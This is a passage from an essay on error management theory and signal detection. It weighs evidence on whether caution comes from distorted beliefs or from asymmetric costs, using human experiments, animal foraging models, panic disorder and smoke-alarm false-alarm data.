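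The largest of these studies also casts the most doubt on the explanation. In *Sex differences in misperceptions of sexual interest*, Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2019) had 1,226 single heterosexual students meet in pairs for three minutes at a time, for a total of 3,850 meetings. After each meeting, both students rated from 1 to 7 how interested they were in the other and how interested the other seemed to be. Men perceived 0.44 points more interest than women did, after allowing for how interested the partner really was. When the model also included the rater's own interest in the partner, openness to casual sex and opinion of his or her own looks, the difference between the sexes fell to 0.03 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

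The rater's own interest mattered most. A one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with 0.54 points more perceived interest, compared with only 0.08 for the same increase in the partner's actual interest. The students learned very little about each other in three minutes, and they seem to have relied on their own feelings instead. Men were more interested on average, so they perceived more interest.

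This may not refute the theory, because selection might have produced overestimation in men by making them keen and making everybody prone to project their own interest onto others. But then a woman as keen as a man would overestimate just as much, and we would not need a special male mechanism for reading women. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that overestimating may benefit anyone, male or female, who is looking for a short-term partner. Their analysis can't fully rule out the reverse, that people become interested in those who seem to like them. An earlier study of friends found no sign of that, though strangers may differ.

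Later findings fit projection fairly well. Hedrih (2026), in *Men who think they are attractive*, reports that heterosexual men saw stronger sexual intent in women's behaviour when the men felt more aroused. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Beyond the Binary* describes a small field study of gay men that found no overestimation. Projection would predict this result on average when two groups are equally interested in each other, but a small sample could also have missed a modest bias.

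Researchers still disagree about whether there is an error to explain. In a release carried by Medical Xpress (2014), the psychologist Robert Kurzban said his own study undermined the case for male overconfidence about sex, and that people are "just better off being right as much as possible". Murray and colleagues replied in 2017 with a preregistered study, with predictions and analysis fixed in advance, and concluded that men do overestimate women's sexual interest. *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought* (Dolan, 2021) reports a study that found no male overestimation and blamed the earlier results on flawed methods. Men often see more sexual interest in women than women report, but how much of the difference is a mistake is unsettled, and the evidence that a specifically male adaptation causes it is weak. Researchers have scrutinized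 judgments of commitment less. Haselton and Buss mention a further sample that replicated their result without the leading questions, but speed-dating studies in which participants rate only sexual interest can't test it.

### Sounds that arrive early

An approaching object has a real arrival time, so an experimenter can check whether a listener's estimate is wrong. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments by John Neuhoff, who moved loudspeakers along cables. Listeners judged that sounds growing louder were moving faster than matched sounds growing fainter. They also judged the louder-growing sounds to be closer than fading sounds at the same distance, and expected approaching sounds to arrive earlier than the sounds actually did. Neuhoff's explanation is that it is better to be ready for a predator or projectile too early than too late.

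Haselton and Nettle report a similar error in experiments where people saw pictures paired with electric shocks and then estimated how often the two had occurred together. People overestimated how often shocks had accompanied snakes and spiders, but not flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. Here too there was a right answer and people erred on the side of caution, so this is better evidence of distorted belief than anything from courtship.

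It is still unclear why selection would favor a distorted belief. Someone who needs two seconds to get out of the way of an approaching object could judge its arrival time correctly and start moving three seconds before it arrives. McKay and Efferson (2010) make this objection in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. They argue that moving early is useful but doesn't require believing that the object will arrive early, and that an accurate estimate is better, all else being equal.

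### Two senses of bias

McKay and Efferson complain that error management theorists don't consistently separate bias in what people do from bias in what they believe. Haselton and Nettle acknowledge the distinction, but then define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the walker who leaps at a sound that is probably the wind has adopted the belief that there is a snake.

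To separate the two kinds of bias, McKay and Efferson define each in a trivial sense and an interesting one. Someone who approaches most of the people in a bar has a behavioural bias in the trivial sense, because they take one action more often than the other. In the interesting sense, a person has a behavioural bias if they make one kind of error more often than the other. The same person can be biased in opposite directions in the two senses. A film star who approaches nearly everyone may still make more errors by missing willing partners than by approaching unwilling ones, because few people would turn him down.

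Beliefs can be biased in the same two senses. In the trivial sense, anyone who thinks one possibility is more likely than another has a cognitive bias, even if the evidence justifies that belief. In the interesting sense, a belief is biased only if it departs systematically from what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same evidence using Bayes' rule. From here on, "behavioural bias" and "cognitive bias" refer to bias in the interesting sense.

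A behavioural bias doesn't require a cognitive one. Suppose that a man will approach a woman if there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested, because a missed opportunity matters much more to him than a rejection. If 2% of women are interested and he knows it, he will approach every woman he meets, and 98% of them will turn him down. His beliefs are accurate, even though someone watching him might conclude that he overestimates women's interest in him.

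McKay and Efferson therefore think that much of error management theory restates expected utility theory, the standard account of choosing under uncertainty by weighting outcomes by their probabilities, which yields the threshold rule derived at the start. Error management theory adds something new only if it includes the claim that selection distorted *belief* to produce cautious behaviour. Since an accurate belief with the right threshold for acting does at least as well, that claim needs a further premise, which Haselton and Nettle had not stated, that something stopped selection from giving people accurate beliefs.

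### How little belief it takes

McKay and Efferson also calculate how weak a belief in danger can be and still produce caution. The table gives the break-even probability for several cost ratios. The last column shows how probable danger must be before a less reliable decision-maker takes the cautious option 90% of the time. This person sometimes chooses the worse option, but less often when more is at stake. The column uses the settings from McKay and Efferson's illustration.

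| Extra cost of a miss ÷ extra cost of a false alarm | Break-even probability | Probability needed for 90% caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 5 | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% |
| 20 | 5% | 8% |

The required belief falls steeply at first and then flattens out. For the unreliable decision-maker, it drops by 58 percentage points as the ratio rises from 1 to 5, but by only 21 more as the ratio rises from 5 to 20. This is because the break-even probability is 1/(1 + ratio), so adding 1 to the ratio changes the denominator by a large proportion when the ratio is small, but by very little when it is already 20. Even a modest difference in how bad the two errors are can therefore make people look very cautious, so a large behavioural bias is poor evidence of a large distortion in belief.

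This flattening appears in percentage points, but for rare dangers proportions matter more. Raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 lowers the break-even probability by less than one percentage point, from about 1% to about 0.1%. But if the real chance of disaster is 0.5%, a precaution is worth taking at the higher ratio and not at the lower one.

Observers also can't tell from behaviour alone which belief produced it. In a second model, McKay and Efferson show that a person becomes more cautious after raising any of three estimates: how likely the danger is, how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm, or how likely it is that the two errors differ in harm at all. Infinitely many combinations of these estimates produce the same behaviour. One estimate can even fall without making the person less cautious, if the others rise enough to compensate.

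Haselton and Nettle unintentionally give a good example. In an experiment they describe, people watched a researcher fill two bottles from one box of sugar. One bottle was labelled "table sugar" and the other was labelled as *not* sodium cyanide, and people preferred the first. They are unlikely to have thought the second contained poison. Since the sugar was identical, they lost nothing by avoiding one bottle, so even the slightest unease was enough to determine their choice.

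An experiment can demonstrate a cognitive bias only if accurate and distorted beliefs lead to different actions. McKay and Efferson show how hard this is to arrange with a study by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett. Participants in a computer game predicted whether their next attempt to find food would succeed, and earned the same amount for every correct prediction. They bet on streaks, although the sequence was as random as coin tosses. Equal payments removed the difference in costs between the two kinds of error, but a player who knew that the sequence was random would still have lost nothing by betting on streaks, because no strategy predicts coin tosses better than any other. McKay and Efferson propose telling players that there will be exactly 50 successes and 50 failures. If the first two attempts succeed, the chance that the third will is then 48 in 98, so a player who still bets on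 a streak can expect to earn less than one who bets against it.

### What could stop selection from producing accurate beliefs

Three years later, in 2013, the biologists Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues took up the argument in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*. They distinguish cognitive biases, which they say can be optimal, from what they call outcome biases, which are suboptimal. This differs from McKay and Efferson's distinction, in which a behavioural bias is often the best possible policy. But like McKay and Efferson, they separate what goes on in the head from how well the resulting behaviour works. They also criticise recent explanations of overconfidence as incomplete.

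*The evolution of error*, by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, replied in the same journal issue. It accepts that people who could accurately estimate probabilities and the harm each error would do would need only a policy of cautious action, but argues that real brains can't always make such estimates. The walker rarely finds out which rustles were snakes, so the information needed for a good estimate is missing. Even with it, weighing every relevant factor would be demanding and prone to error. A bias might also have been faster to use or needed fewer biological resources, or it might have been able to evolve from existing machinery. Finally, a better design may have been out of reach because every step towards it would have left the animal worse off. Selection would then have produced the best design nearby.

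These are reasonable suggestions, but several of them favour cautious action just as much as distorted belief. A reflex that makes the walker leap at faint rustles is as quick as an inflated estimate of the number of snakes, takes no more effort, and requires no estimate. Selection would favour a false belief if the mind acted on its beliefs through some general procedure, because it would then be easier to make snakes seem likelier than to lower the threshold for snakes alone. McKay and Efferson note that this fits badly with the usual view in evolutionary psychology that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, since selection should then be free to tune each one separately. They suggest instead that the brain circuitry for accurate inference may require too many resources, and leave it to others to find out.

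Johnson and colleagues also quote the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who concluded that man "is not Bayesian at all". That shows accurate belief isn't guaranteed, but people who reason badly could err in any direction, and the theory requires them to err in the direction that used to be safer. An apparent error may also result from the experimental setting. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, point out that researchers usually find such biases in very simple settings, unlike the varied world in which the decision rules behind them evolved.

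Another argument for accurate beliefs is that people use the same belief for many decisions. A walker who wrongly thinks the grass is full of snakes will leap when it is wise to leap, but will also waste an afternoon if asked to hunt snakes for food. A low threshold for leaping would produce the same leaps without affecting the decision to hunt. Distorting the belief is a reasonable substitute only when the same kind of error is the less harmful one in nearly all the decisions that depend on that belief.

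### Red, blue and Swiss francs

McKay and Efferson later worked with the economist Ernst Fehr to test the effects of present costs and inherited biases separately. Their 2020 paper, *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, presents a model and an experiment with the same structure.

In the model, people receive signals that point to "snake" or "stick" and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The bias makes them see "snake" more often than they realise. Suppose there is no snake, and people think signals are right 90% of the time, but the bias makes them see a snake in 20% of cases instead of 10%. Their belief in a snake will then tend to rise only while it is below 1 in 8. Above that it tends to fall, because the correct signals outweigh the bias. These people never become sure that the path is safe, but they don't become convinced there is a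 snake either. If they think signals are right only 60% of the time, a bias that raises false sightings from 40% to 60% tends to increase their belief in a snake from any starting point. The distortion is therefore most dangerous when people think their evidence is poor.

The experiment took place at the University of Zurich, with 670 participants in 20 sessions. Before each round, one participant rolled a die out of sight to decide whether the hidden state was red, with a probability of one third, or blue. The others, typically 34 people, each saw a private signal that was right 60% of the time, then guessed in turn. In some sessions they could also see earlier guesses. When costs were equal, a right guess earned 3 francs and a wrong one lost 3. When costs were unequal, both amounts doubled to 6 francs if the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue.

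To activate an inherited bias, Efferson and colleagues changed the wording for some groups. These participants read "we will reward you" or "we will punish you" instead of reading that their income would rise or fall if the state was red. The new wording was meant to suggest an unseen agent because, according to one popular hypothesis, humans evolved to suspect hidden agents too readily.

Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time when costs were equal and 58.8% when they were unequal. Changing the wording had no detectable effect.

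Merely doubling the cost of missing red had such a large effect because it changed the best guess after a red signal. Someone who sees a red signal should think red is 43% likely, and someone who sees a blue signal should think it 25% likely. With equal costs, the break-even probability is 50%, so a perfect reasoner always guesses blue. Doubling the cost of missing red lowers the break-even probability to 33% but leaves the beliefs unchanged. Because 33% lies between 25% and 43%, the perfect reasoner now guesses red after every red signal, which is about 47% of the time.

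Real participants guessed red more often than that under both sets of costs. Some will have guessed carelessly, and some may have wanted very strongly to avoid the 6-franc loss. Distorted beliefs could also account for part of the excess, because Efferson and colleagues drew their conclusions from people's choices and did not ask how likely they thought red was. Efferson and colleagues accept that the wording may have been too weak to activate a bias, so its failure does not show that people lack one. In the groups with equal costs and no view of earlier guesses, the wording appeared to raise red guesses by about 3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 21 points fewer to 6.5 points more. The experiment shows that present costs can produce a large behavioural bias by themselves, but it provides much less evidence about inherited cognitive biases.

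### Reporting a 5% risk as 5%

The same distinction applies when somebody warns the public. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a dam will fail this winter. Lowering the reservoir would prevent the failure but cost $1 million in lost electricity, while a failure would do $100 million of damage. As with the walker, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the break-even probability is 1%. At 5%, doing nothing has an expected loss of $5 million. The engineer can insist on lowering the reservoir and also say that the dam will most likely hold.

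Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% can consistently support expensive precautions, though people often assume that anyone who demands drastic action must think disaster probable. Whether the precautions are worthwhile depends on how much they cost and how much they reduce the danger.

If the engineer says 50% to be safe, the exaggeration doesn't change the decision about the reservoir, since 5% was already enough. But it could distort the town council's other decisions. Suppose moving everyone out of the valley for good would cost $20 million and prevent the same $100 million of damage. This is worthwhile only if failure is at least 20% likely, so the council should refuse at 5%. If it believes the risk is 50%, it will agree and spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million.

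This exaggeration counts the unequal costs twice. In McKay and Efferson's model, the probability of danger and the cost ratio are separate terms, and raising either makes a person more cautious. Suppose the engineer allows for the cost ratio by multiplying the odds of failure by 99. Odds of 1 to 19, which is 5%, become 99 to 19, and the engineer announces a probability of 84%. The council then weighs the costs itself and lowers the reservoir whenever the announced probability is above 1%. Because the ratio of 99 has been applied twice, the council will lower the reservoir whenever the true odds are higher than 1 to 99 × 99, a probability of about 0.01%. At that level it gives up $1 million to avoid an expected loss of about $10,000.

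If the speaker and the listener each allow for a cost ratio of R, they end up with the policy that would be right for a ratio of R². This mistake gets worse as the imbalance grows, so exaggeration does the most damage when it is most tempting. If the council learns that the engineer exaggerates, it may also discount the next warning, even if that warning is accurate.

Exaggeration would work if the council ignored costs and acted only when it thought failure was more likely than not. Multiplying the odds by 99 would then always produce the right decision, because the inflated probability passes 50% just when the true one passes 1%. A distorted belief could help an animal that can't weigh costs in the same way. But the speaker has to know that the listener ignores costs. A public audience includes people who weigh costs and people who don't, and no single inflated number is right for both.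 Stating the probability and the costs separately is safer, since people who can weigh them will, and the engineer can recommend a decision to the rest.

A simple exaggerated rule can also help people who have no time to calculate. Johnson and colleagues give the example of crossing the road as if a car were always coming, and cite a model of foraging animals in which overestimating the risk of predators does only slight harm within a certain range. Such rules are suitable when a single decision depends on them, the precaution takes little effort and the consequences of error remain stable. They become dangerous when other people react. Johnson and colleagues' survey includes the political scientist Philip Tetlock's argument that a state does better to overestimate a rival's hostility than to underestimate it. But if both states arm themselves on that advice, each gives the other real evidence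 of hostility, and the false alarm is no longer a minor error.

People can follow an exaggerated rule without believing it. Those who handle guns, for example, learn to treat every gun as loaded. The rule works very well for deciding where to point a gun, but someone who believed it would make mistakes in other decisions, such as whether to buy ammunition.

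## Repeated decisions, limited reserves and learning from alarms

An impala hears suspicious noises all its life and draws on the same energy reserves every time it flees. The harm from a needless flight therefore depends on how much energy the impala has left and how soon it will have to run again. Nesse's example applies the one-off threshold rule with a fixed loss of 300 kcal per flight, whether the impala has just eaten or is close to starving.

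Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, built this into signal detection theory and called the result state-dependent detection theory. The animal has a separate threshold for each level of its energy reserves. The theory calculates how much each of the two errors changes the animal's chances of surviving and reproducing, rather than assuming these values in advance.

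### A threshold for each level of hunger

Later the same year, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) used the method in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* to ask how an animal should respond when predators become more common. In each period the animal hears a noise and either forages or flees. It burns one unit of reserves each period and finds two if it forages, so its reserves rise by one when it forages and fall by one when it flees. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves reach zero, and it reproduces when they reach ten. The chance that a predator is present, p, is the same in every period, and the noise has a d′ of 2.

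An animal with one unit of reserves left must forage no matter what it hears, because fleeing would starve it. A well-fed animal can flee from fainter noises without starving, so the best threshold for fleeing falls as reserves grow.

Suppose an animal has five units of reserves and p is 10%. If no predator is there, foraging raises its reserves to six units, which gives it a 90.4% chance of living to reproduce. Fleeing lowers them to four units, which gives it an 85.6% chance. A false alarm therefore reduces its chance by about 4.9 percentage points, while a miss reduces it by the full 85.6, about 17.5 times as much. Because there are nine safe periods for every dangerous one, the animal should flee when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9/17.5, or 0.51. This threshold is 0.67 standard deviations above the peak of the noise curve.

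Trimmer and colleagues found that the best threshold rose as p, the share of periods with predators, went from 5% to 10% to 20%, so the animal should ignore noises that it would have fled from in a safer place. The standard prediction, which Nesse called "consistent with intuition", is that the animal should flee more readily when predators are more common. If p is 20% and the two costs stay as they were, the required ratio drops to 4/17.5, or 0.23, and the threshold drops to 0.26. The standard prediction fails because the 90.4% and the 85.6% also depend on p.

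### Why more danger can raise the threshold

The reversal can occur without starvation. In *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, McNamara and Trimmer (2019) removed starvation from the model and gave the animal one threshold for all levels of reserves, which makes the mathematics short enough to follow by hand.

Let θ be the probability that the animal eventually gets its reserves one unit above their present level. To gain k units it must do this k times, with probability θᵏ, so the best threshold is the one that makes θ largest. In any period the animal forages and survives with probability b, which gains the unit at once. With probability a it runs, which leaves it two units short, and it then succeeds with probability θ². Therefore

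θ = b + aθ².

Suppose the animal is one unit short of reproducing, and count reproduction as 1. Foraging in safety is then worth 1, running is worth θ², and foraging beside a predator is worth 0. The extra cost of a false alarm is 1 − θ² and the extra cost of a miss is θ². The animal should run when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [(1 − θ²)/θ²].

More danger makes the first bracket smaller, as in the standard rule, but it also makes θ smaller, which makes the second bracket larger. A false alarm now does more harm because the animal will have to regain the lost unit in a dangerous place, and a miss does less harm because an animal with poor prospects has less to lose by dying. The table gives the solutions to these equations for a d′ of 2.

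| Danger present in | θ | Safe periods per dangerous one | Cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss | Required likelihood ratio | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of periods | 0.990 | 19 | 0.021 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.976 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.931 | 4 | 0.155 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the number of safe periods per dangerous one falls by a factor of 4.75, but the cost ratio rises by a factor of 7.4, so the threshold goes up.

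This makes the animal less responsive to any given noise, but it runs slightly more often overall. The false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 22%, while the share of all periods in which the animal runs rises from 33% to 36%, because more of the noises now come from predators.

When danger is present in 20% of periods, an animal that needs five more units gets them 70% of the time with the best threshold. If it keeps the threshold that was best at 10%, which is lower and so more cautious, it still succeeds 69% of the time. But if it follows the standard prediction, with the losses from errors fixed at their old values, it lowers its threshold to 0.20. It then runs in more than half of all periods, its reserves shrink on average, and it succeeds only 36% of the time.

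### When the standard prediction survives

Trimmer and colleagues call the conventional wisdom "thoroughly misleading", which is too strong, since their own extensions restore it in several cases. One is background mortality, a risk of death from disease or accident that the animal cannot avoid. Where predators are very rare, the main danger of fleeing is that the animal dies of something else before it reproduces, so only a loud noise justifies running. As predators become more common, a moderately loud noise is more likely to mean danger, and the threshold for fleeing falls, as the conventional wisdom predicts. It rises again only when predators are so common that the animal doesn't have the energy to keep running.

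Even a small background risk matters. If the animal has a 1% chance per period of dying from other causes, McNamara and Trimmer's equations give a best threshold of 1.56 when predators are present in 1% of periods and 0.94 when they are present in 10%. The threshold is lowest, at about 0.91, when predators are present in around 15% of periods. So for uncommon dangers, the old advice to be warier as danger increases still holds.

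The danger must also last. An animal that expects predators to move on soon should hide and eat later, but one that expects them to stay gains nothing by waiting. Fleeing must also use up reserves that the animal has to replace. If its reserves stay level when it flees, the standard prediction holds. When these conditions are met, the argument applies to more than feeding. Trimmer and colleagues find the same reversal for a small bird that only has to survive the winter, and Turner and colleagues find that when predators are very common, selection can act against heeding other species' alarm calls.

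The theory also suggests that if danger persists and fleeing drains an animal's reserves, the animals that react most strongly to an ambiguous signal may be the ones that feel safest. Animal welfare researchers sometimes interpret a strong reaction as a sign that the animal feels endangered, which could be a mistake under these conditions.

Experiments have given this mixed support. In *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, Meuthen (2025) exposed snails from hatching either to an extract of crushed snails, which signals a predator, or to plain water. At 28 days old, 373 snails received a fresh dose of one or the other. The extract made more snails in both groups crawl out of the water, but those raised with it responded less. They also responded less to plain water, so Meuthen counts the result as partial support. The snails had plenty of food and nothing attacked them, so they may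 simply have learned that the smell was harmless. Bird studies are similarly ambiguous. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of unimodal and multimodal predation risk assessment* finds smaller responses when researchers simulated danger for longer, but the longer studies also tended to measure different kinds of response.

### When the budget for caution runs out

False alarms can lead to an animal's death even if it never starves and the false threat never harms it. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih modelled what happens when harmless newcomers that look like predators, such as ecotourists, arrive in an animal's habitat. The animal runs from them when its reserves are high. When its reserves are low, it has to forage even if it senses danger, and then real predators catch it. In one example, with newcomers present 22.5% of the time, the animal's expected number of offspring fell by about 75%. Even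 if half the predators disappear when the newcomers arrive, the animal may live longer but have fewer young, because it seldom builds up enough reserves to breed.

Resetting the thresholds hardly helped. After the animal had adapted as well as it could, reproduction was still more than 60% below its old level. Most of the loss occurred because the animal could not tell tourists from predators.

Institutions have limited reserves too. Suppose a health agency can send a team to investigate a suspected outbreak. A visit costs $1,000 and prevents $100,000 of harm if the outbreak is real, so by the one-off rule the agency should go whenever the probability is above 1%. But it can make only 50 visits a year, and it receives 50 reports a year with a probability of at least 10%. A visit to a 1% case replaces one that would have prevented at least $10,000 of harm on average, so the right threshold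 is 10%. If outbreaks become more common and 50 reports a year reach 20%, the threshold should rise to 20%, just as the animal's does. An agency that keeps to 1% will use all its visits by spring and have to ignore even a near-certain outbreak in the autumn, like the animal with one unit left.

Unlike the animal, the agency may be able to get more reserves. Visiting a report just below the 10% threshold prevents nearly $10,000 of harm on average and costs $1,000, so hiring another team is better than turning the report away. Limited reserves justify a higher threshold only while the budget is fixed. Staff time, political attention and the public's willingness to be disrupted are harder to increase than the number of vehicles, so they are more likely to stay limited.

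### The fox that stops digging

So far the animal has known how common danger is. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, consider an animal that must learn this from experience. A fox comes across a series of burrows, each containing either a rabbit, worth 1 unit, or a badger, which does 1 unit of harm. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in a good environment and three quarters in a bad one, and the fox starts out thinking the two environments equally likely. At each burrow it can dig or walk on. If it walks on, it neither gains nor loses anything, and it learns nothing about the environment. Either way, it has a 5% chance of dying before it reaches the next burrow.

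Each badger the fox finds triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger, the probability of a bad environment is 75%. Digging again would lose the fox a quarter of a unit on average, but it should still dig, because finding a rabbit would return the odds to even and might lead to a lifetime of good hunting. Once badgers outnumber rabbits by two, the probability of a bad environment is 90%, so another try is no longer worthwhile and the fox gives up on burrows.

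In a good environment, the chance that badgers ever get two ahead is (1/3)², or one in nine. This matches Meacham and Bergstrom's result that after 20 burrows, 11.1% of foxes in good environments wrongly believe they are in bad ones. More than half of these foxes gave up after two burrows. A fox that gives up by mistake never finds out, and it loses about 10 units over the rest of an average life. In bad environments, only 0.2% of foxes wrongly believe they are in good ones, because an over-optimistic fox keeps digging and keeps meeting badgers.

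These foxes have no cognitive bias. Across both environments, 10% of those that give up are wrong to do so, as their 90% confidence implies. Yet the population as a whole makes many more errors of caution than of boldness. Natural selection wouldn't favour a more hopeful rule, because foxes that followed it would lose more to badgers in bad environments than they gained in good ones. Meacham and Bergstrom suggest that this is why anxiety disorders affect only some people, which the smoke detector principle doesn't explain by itself. They see the same pattern in people who believe they can't sing, avoid singing, and so never discover that they can.

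### Habituation and panic

An alarm that goes off repeatedly can become either harder or easier to trigger. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* folds its leaflets when touched, but if the touches continue, it reopens them and stops reacting. *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out that a plant can't photosynthesise properly with its leaves closed, so it needs to stay open through a rainstorm. Nesse describes such habituation as a sensible adjustment, since repeated exposure without harm is evidence that the cue is safe. But repeated attacks by a predator should lower the threshold for alarm, because each attack suggests that predators are about and each narrow escape suggests that the margin of safety is small.

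Nesse suggests that panic disorder may arise when this second adjustment responds to false alarms. After a panic attack with no external cause, people become more cautious and more prone to further attacks, as if they had met a real danger. Those attacks lower the threshold again. Habituation depends on what happened after the alarm, but in panic the alarm itself counts as evidence of danger, so the process can escalate without any real danger. Drugs that block the attacks may therefore also let the threshold rise, by breaking the cycle, as well as relieving symptoms.

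An institution makes the same mistake if it measures danger by counting its own alerts. A lower threshold produces more alerts, which then seem to justify lowering it further. Counting confirmed cases avoids this, but only if somebody checks what caused each alert.

Many people with panic disorder develop agoraphobia and stay at home, sometimes for weeks. Nesse notes that modern life makes this possible. Limited food reserves may once have curbed this avoidance, because hunger would have forced people out to gather food, and they would have discovered that most outings were safe. People with plenty of food at home can go on avoiding this evidence, and well-funded institutions can likewise go on avoiding evidence about the risks they fear.

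### Trials, and failures that would be final

The obvious remedy is to take the risk again in a limited way. Meacham and Bergstrom note that their model predicts that exposure therapy will succeed. In this therapy, anxious patients repeatedly face what they fear and find that it doesn't harm them. The exposure has to last long enough to be informative. According to Nesse, brief exposures don't cure simple phobias, but exposures of many minutes to hours reliably do.

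People may sometimes experiment without meaning to. Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, had 36 volunteers accept or reject 50 grey circles each. A good circle earned a point and a bad one lost a point. The shade gave a clue to which was which, and volunteers learned nothing about the circles they rejected. In the rule that best described their choices, the chance of accepting a circle rises smoothly with its expected payoff, instead of jumping from zero to 100%. Someone who chooses this way will sometimes accept a circle that looks slightly bad, perhaps only through inconsistency, and will then learn whether it was good.

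Institutions have a stronger reason to run trials than a single fox does, because they can share the results. Suppose a fox that is 90% sure it is in a bad environment digs four more burrows, losing 1.6 units on average. It has a 3.5% chance of finding four rabbits in a row, which would make a good environment 90% likely and further digging worth about 8 units to any fox living there. What the fox might learn is therefore worth only 0.28 units to it, less than it loses by digging. But if 100 foxes can learn from the trial, the information is worth 28 units, and it makes sense for them to make up the digger's loss. Similarly, when an authority bans something after two early accidents, the ban may be right for each user separately but wrong for all of them together, unless somebody continues testing.

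The remedy has a limit because the model assumes that badgers hurt foxes but never kill them. Suppose instead that one failure would be final. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per trial, we would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. But if the risk is in fact 1 in 1,000, running 3,000 trials has a 95% chance of causing the disaster. Trials help only when a failed trial does much less harm than a failure in full use. Engineers can let a scale model of a dam burst, for instance, though how much they learn depends on how closely it resembles the real dam. Some of the disasters that people fear from AI would be final and have no past cases to learn from, so trials can test only smaller failures that might resemble them.

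When trying is too dangerous, an animal can partly rely on observation instead. In Meacham and Bergstrom's second model, the fox listens at the burrow before deciding whether to enter. Badgers occupy a fifth of the burrows in both environments, but they are much louder than rabbits in a good environment and only slightly louder in a bad one. Meeting a badger now does 19 times as much harm as meeting a rabbit does good. The fox learns a little from every sound, even at burrows it leaves alone, so no fox holds a false belief permanently. But correction is slow, and after 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in good environments still think they are in bad ones, compared with 4.5% who make the opposite mistake. Listening can also create false fears, because a fox that has never met a badger may conclude from a run of misleading sounds that badgers are hard to detect.

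## How people respond to repeated false alarms

An impala acts on its own alarm, but a public warning such as a siren prevents harm only if the people who hear it act on it. Each false alarm may therefore cause harm later by making people less likely to respond to a real danger. Nesse's rule does not include this drop in response, known as the cry-wolf effect.

Suppose a town has a tornado siren. Sheltering loses the town 1 unit if everyone does it for a false alarm and saves 99 if everyone does it for a real tornado. As with the walker on the path, the siren should sound whenever a tornado is at least 1% likely. If only half the town ever responds, a false alarm does half as much harm and a true one half as much good, so the threshold stays at 1%. Low response by itself is no reason to sound the siren less often. The threshold rises only if false alarms make people less likely to respond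 to later warnings. If each false alarm leads 1% of the town to ignore the next real warning, it does another 0.99 units of harm, and the threshold roughly doubles to 2%. If those people ignore the next ten real warnings, it rises to about 10%. Failing to sound the siren for a real tornado may also destroy trust, which would lower the threshold.

So the case for frequent false alarms survives a small cry-wolf effect, but a large and lasting one would weaken it considerably.

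### Smoke alarms without batteries

Smoke detectors, which gave Nesse's principle its name, are a useful case because their owners can switch them off. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission interviewed people in 1,060 homes for its *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024). In the previous year, 42% of households with smoke alarms had heard one go off when there was no fire, and 77% of those blamed cooking. Only 3% had had an accidental fire. Smoke alarms had alerted 21 households, about 2% of the total, to such a fire, so roughly twenty households had a false alarm for every one that had a useful warning.

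Yet few people admitted to disabling an alarm. About 8% of households thought that some of their smoke alarms didn't work, and 27% of those, or about 2% of all households, said they had disabled one on purpose. Not all of them were silencing false alarms. Of the twelve that had disconnected an alarm, four called it a nuisance, and of the nine that had taken out batteries, four complained of nonstop beeping or chirping. That makes at most eight households in a survey of more than a thousand. The true number is probably higher, since people may not like to admit this to a safety inspector, and CPSC found the battery missing from 4% of the alarms it tested.

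Fire records look worse. Ahrens (2019), in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, examined fires from 2012 to 2016 that were large enough to set off an alarm. When an alarm was present, it failed in 12% of fires, and in 43% of those failures the battery was missing or disconnected. These failures with a missing or disconnected battery made up about 5% of the fires where an alarm was present. Ahrens says that people often disconnect the power because of unwanted alarms, but the records don't show why the battery was missing or disconnected. ULSE's *Helping to Reduce Cooking Nuisance Alarms with UL 217* reports that deliberate disconnection was also the most common reason for alarm failure in fatal fires from 2014 to 2018.

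Disabling a smoke alarm to avoid false alarms is probably a mistake. Ahrens counts 5.7 deaths per 1,000 reported fires where an alarm sounded and 12.3 where none did, a 54% reduction in risk. Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) gives a newer estimate of 60%. The United States had about 355,400 reported home fires a year among some 120 million households. If the alarms account for the whole difference in Ahrens's figures, they save about one life a year for every 50,000 households. At $10 million a life, a working alarm is worth about $200 a year to each household, before counting injuries and damage. Someone who sets off the alarm by burning toast once a month would have to value avoiding each false alarm at more than $16 to justify disabling it. Careful people probably keep their alarms working and also have less deadly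 fires, so the real benefit may be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to change this conclusion.

A better remedy is to place the alarm at least 10 feet from the stove, but CPSC found that 53% of the smoke alarms nearest the kitchen were closer than that. Another is to use a model with a button that silences it for a few minutes. False alarms also have a small use as unplanned tests. A third of households never press the test button, and a quarter of those say they don't need to because the alarm goes off now and then anyway.

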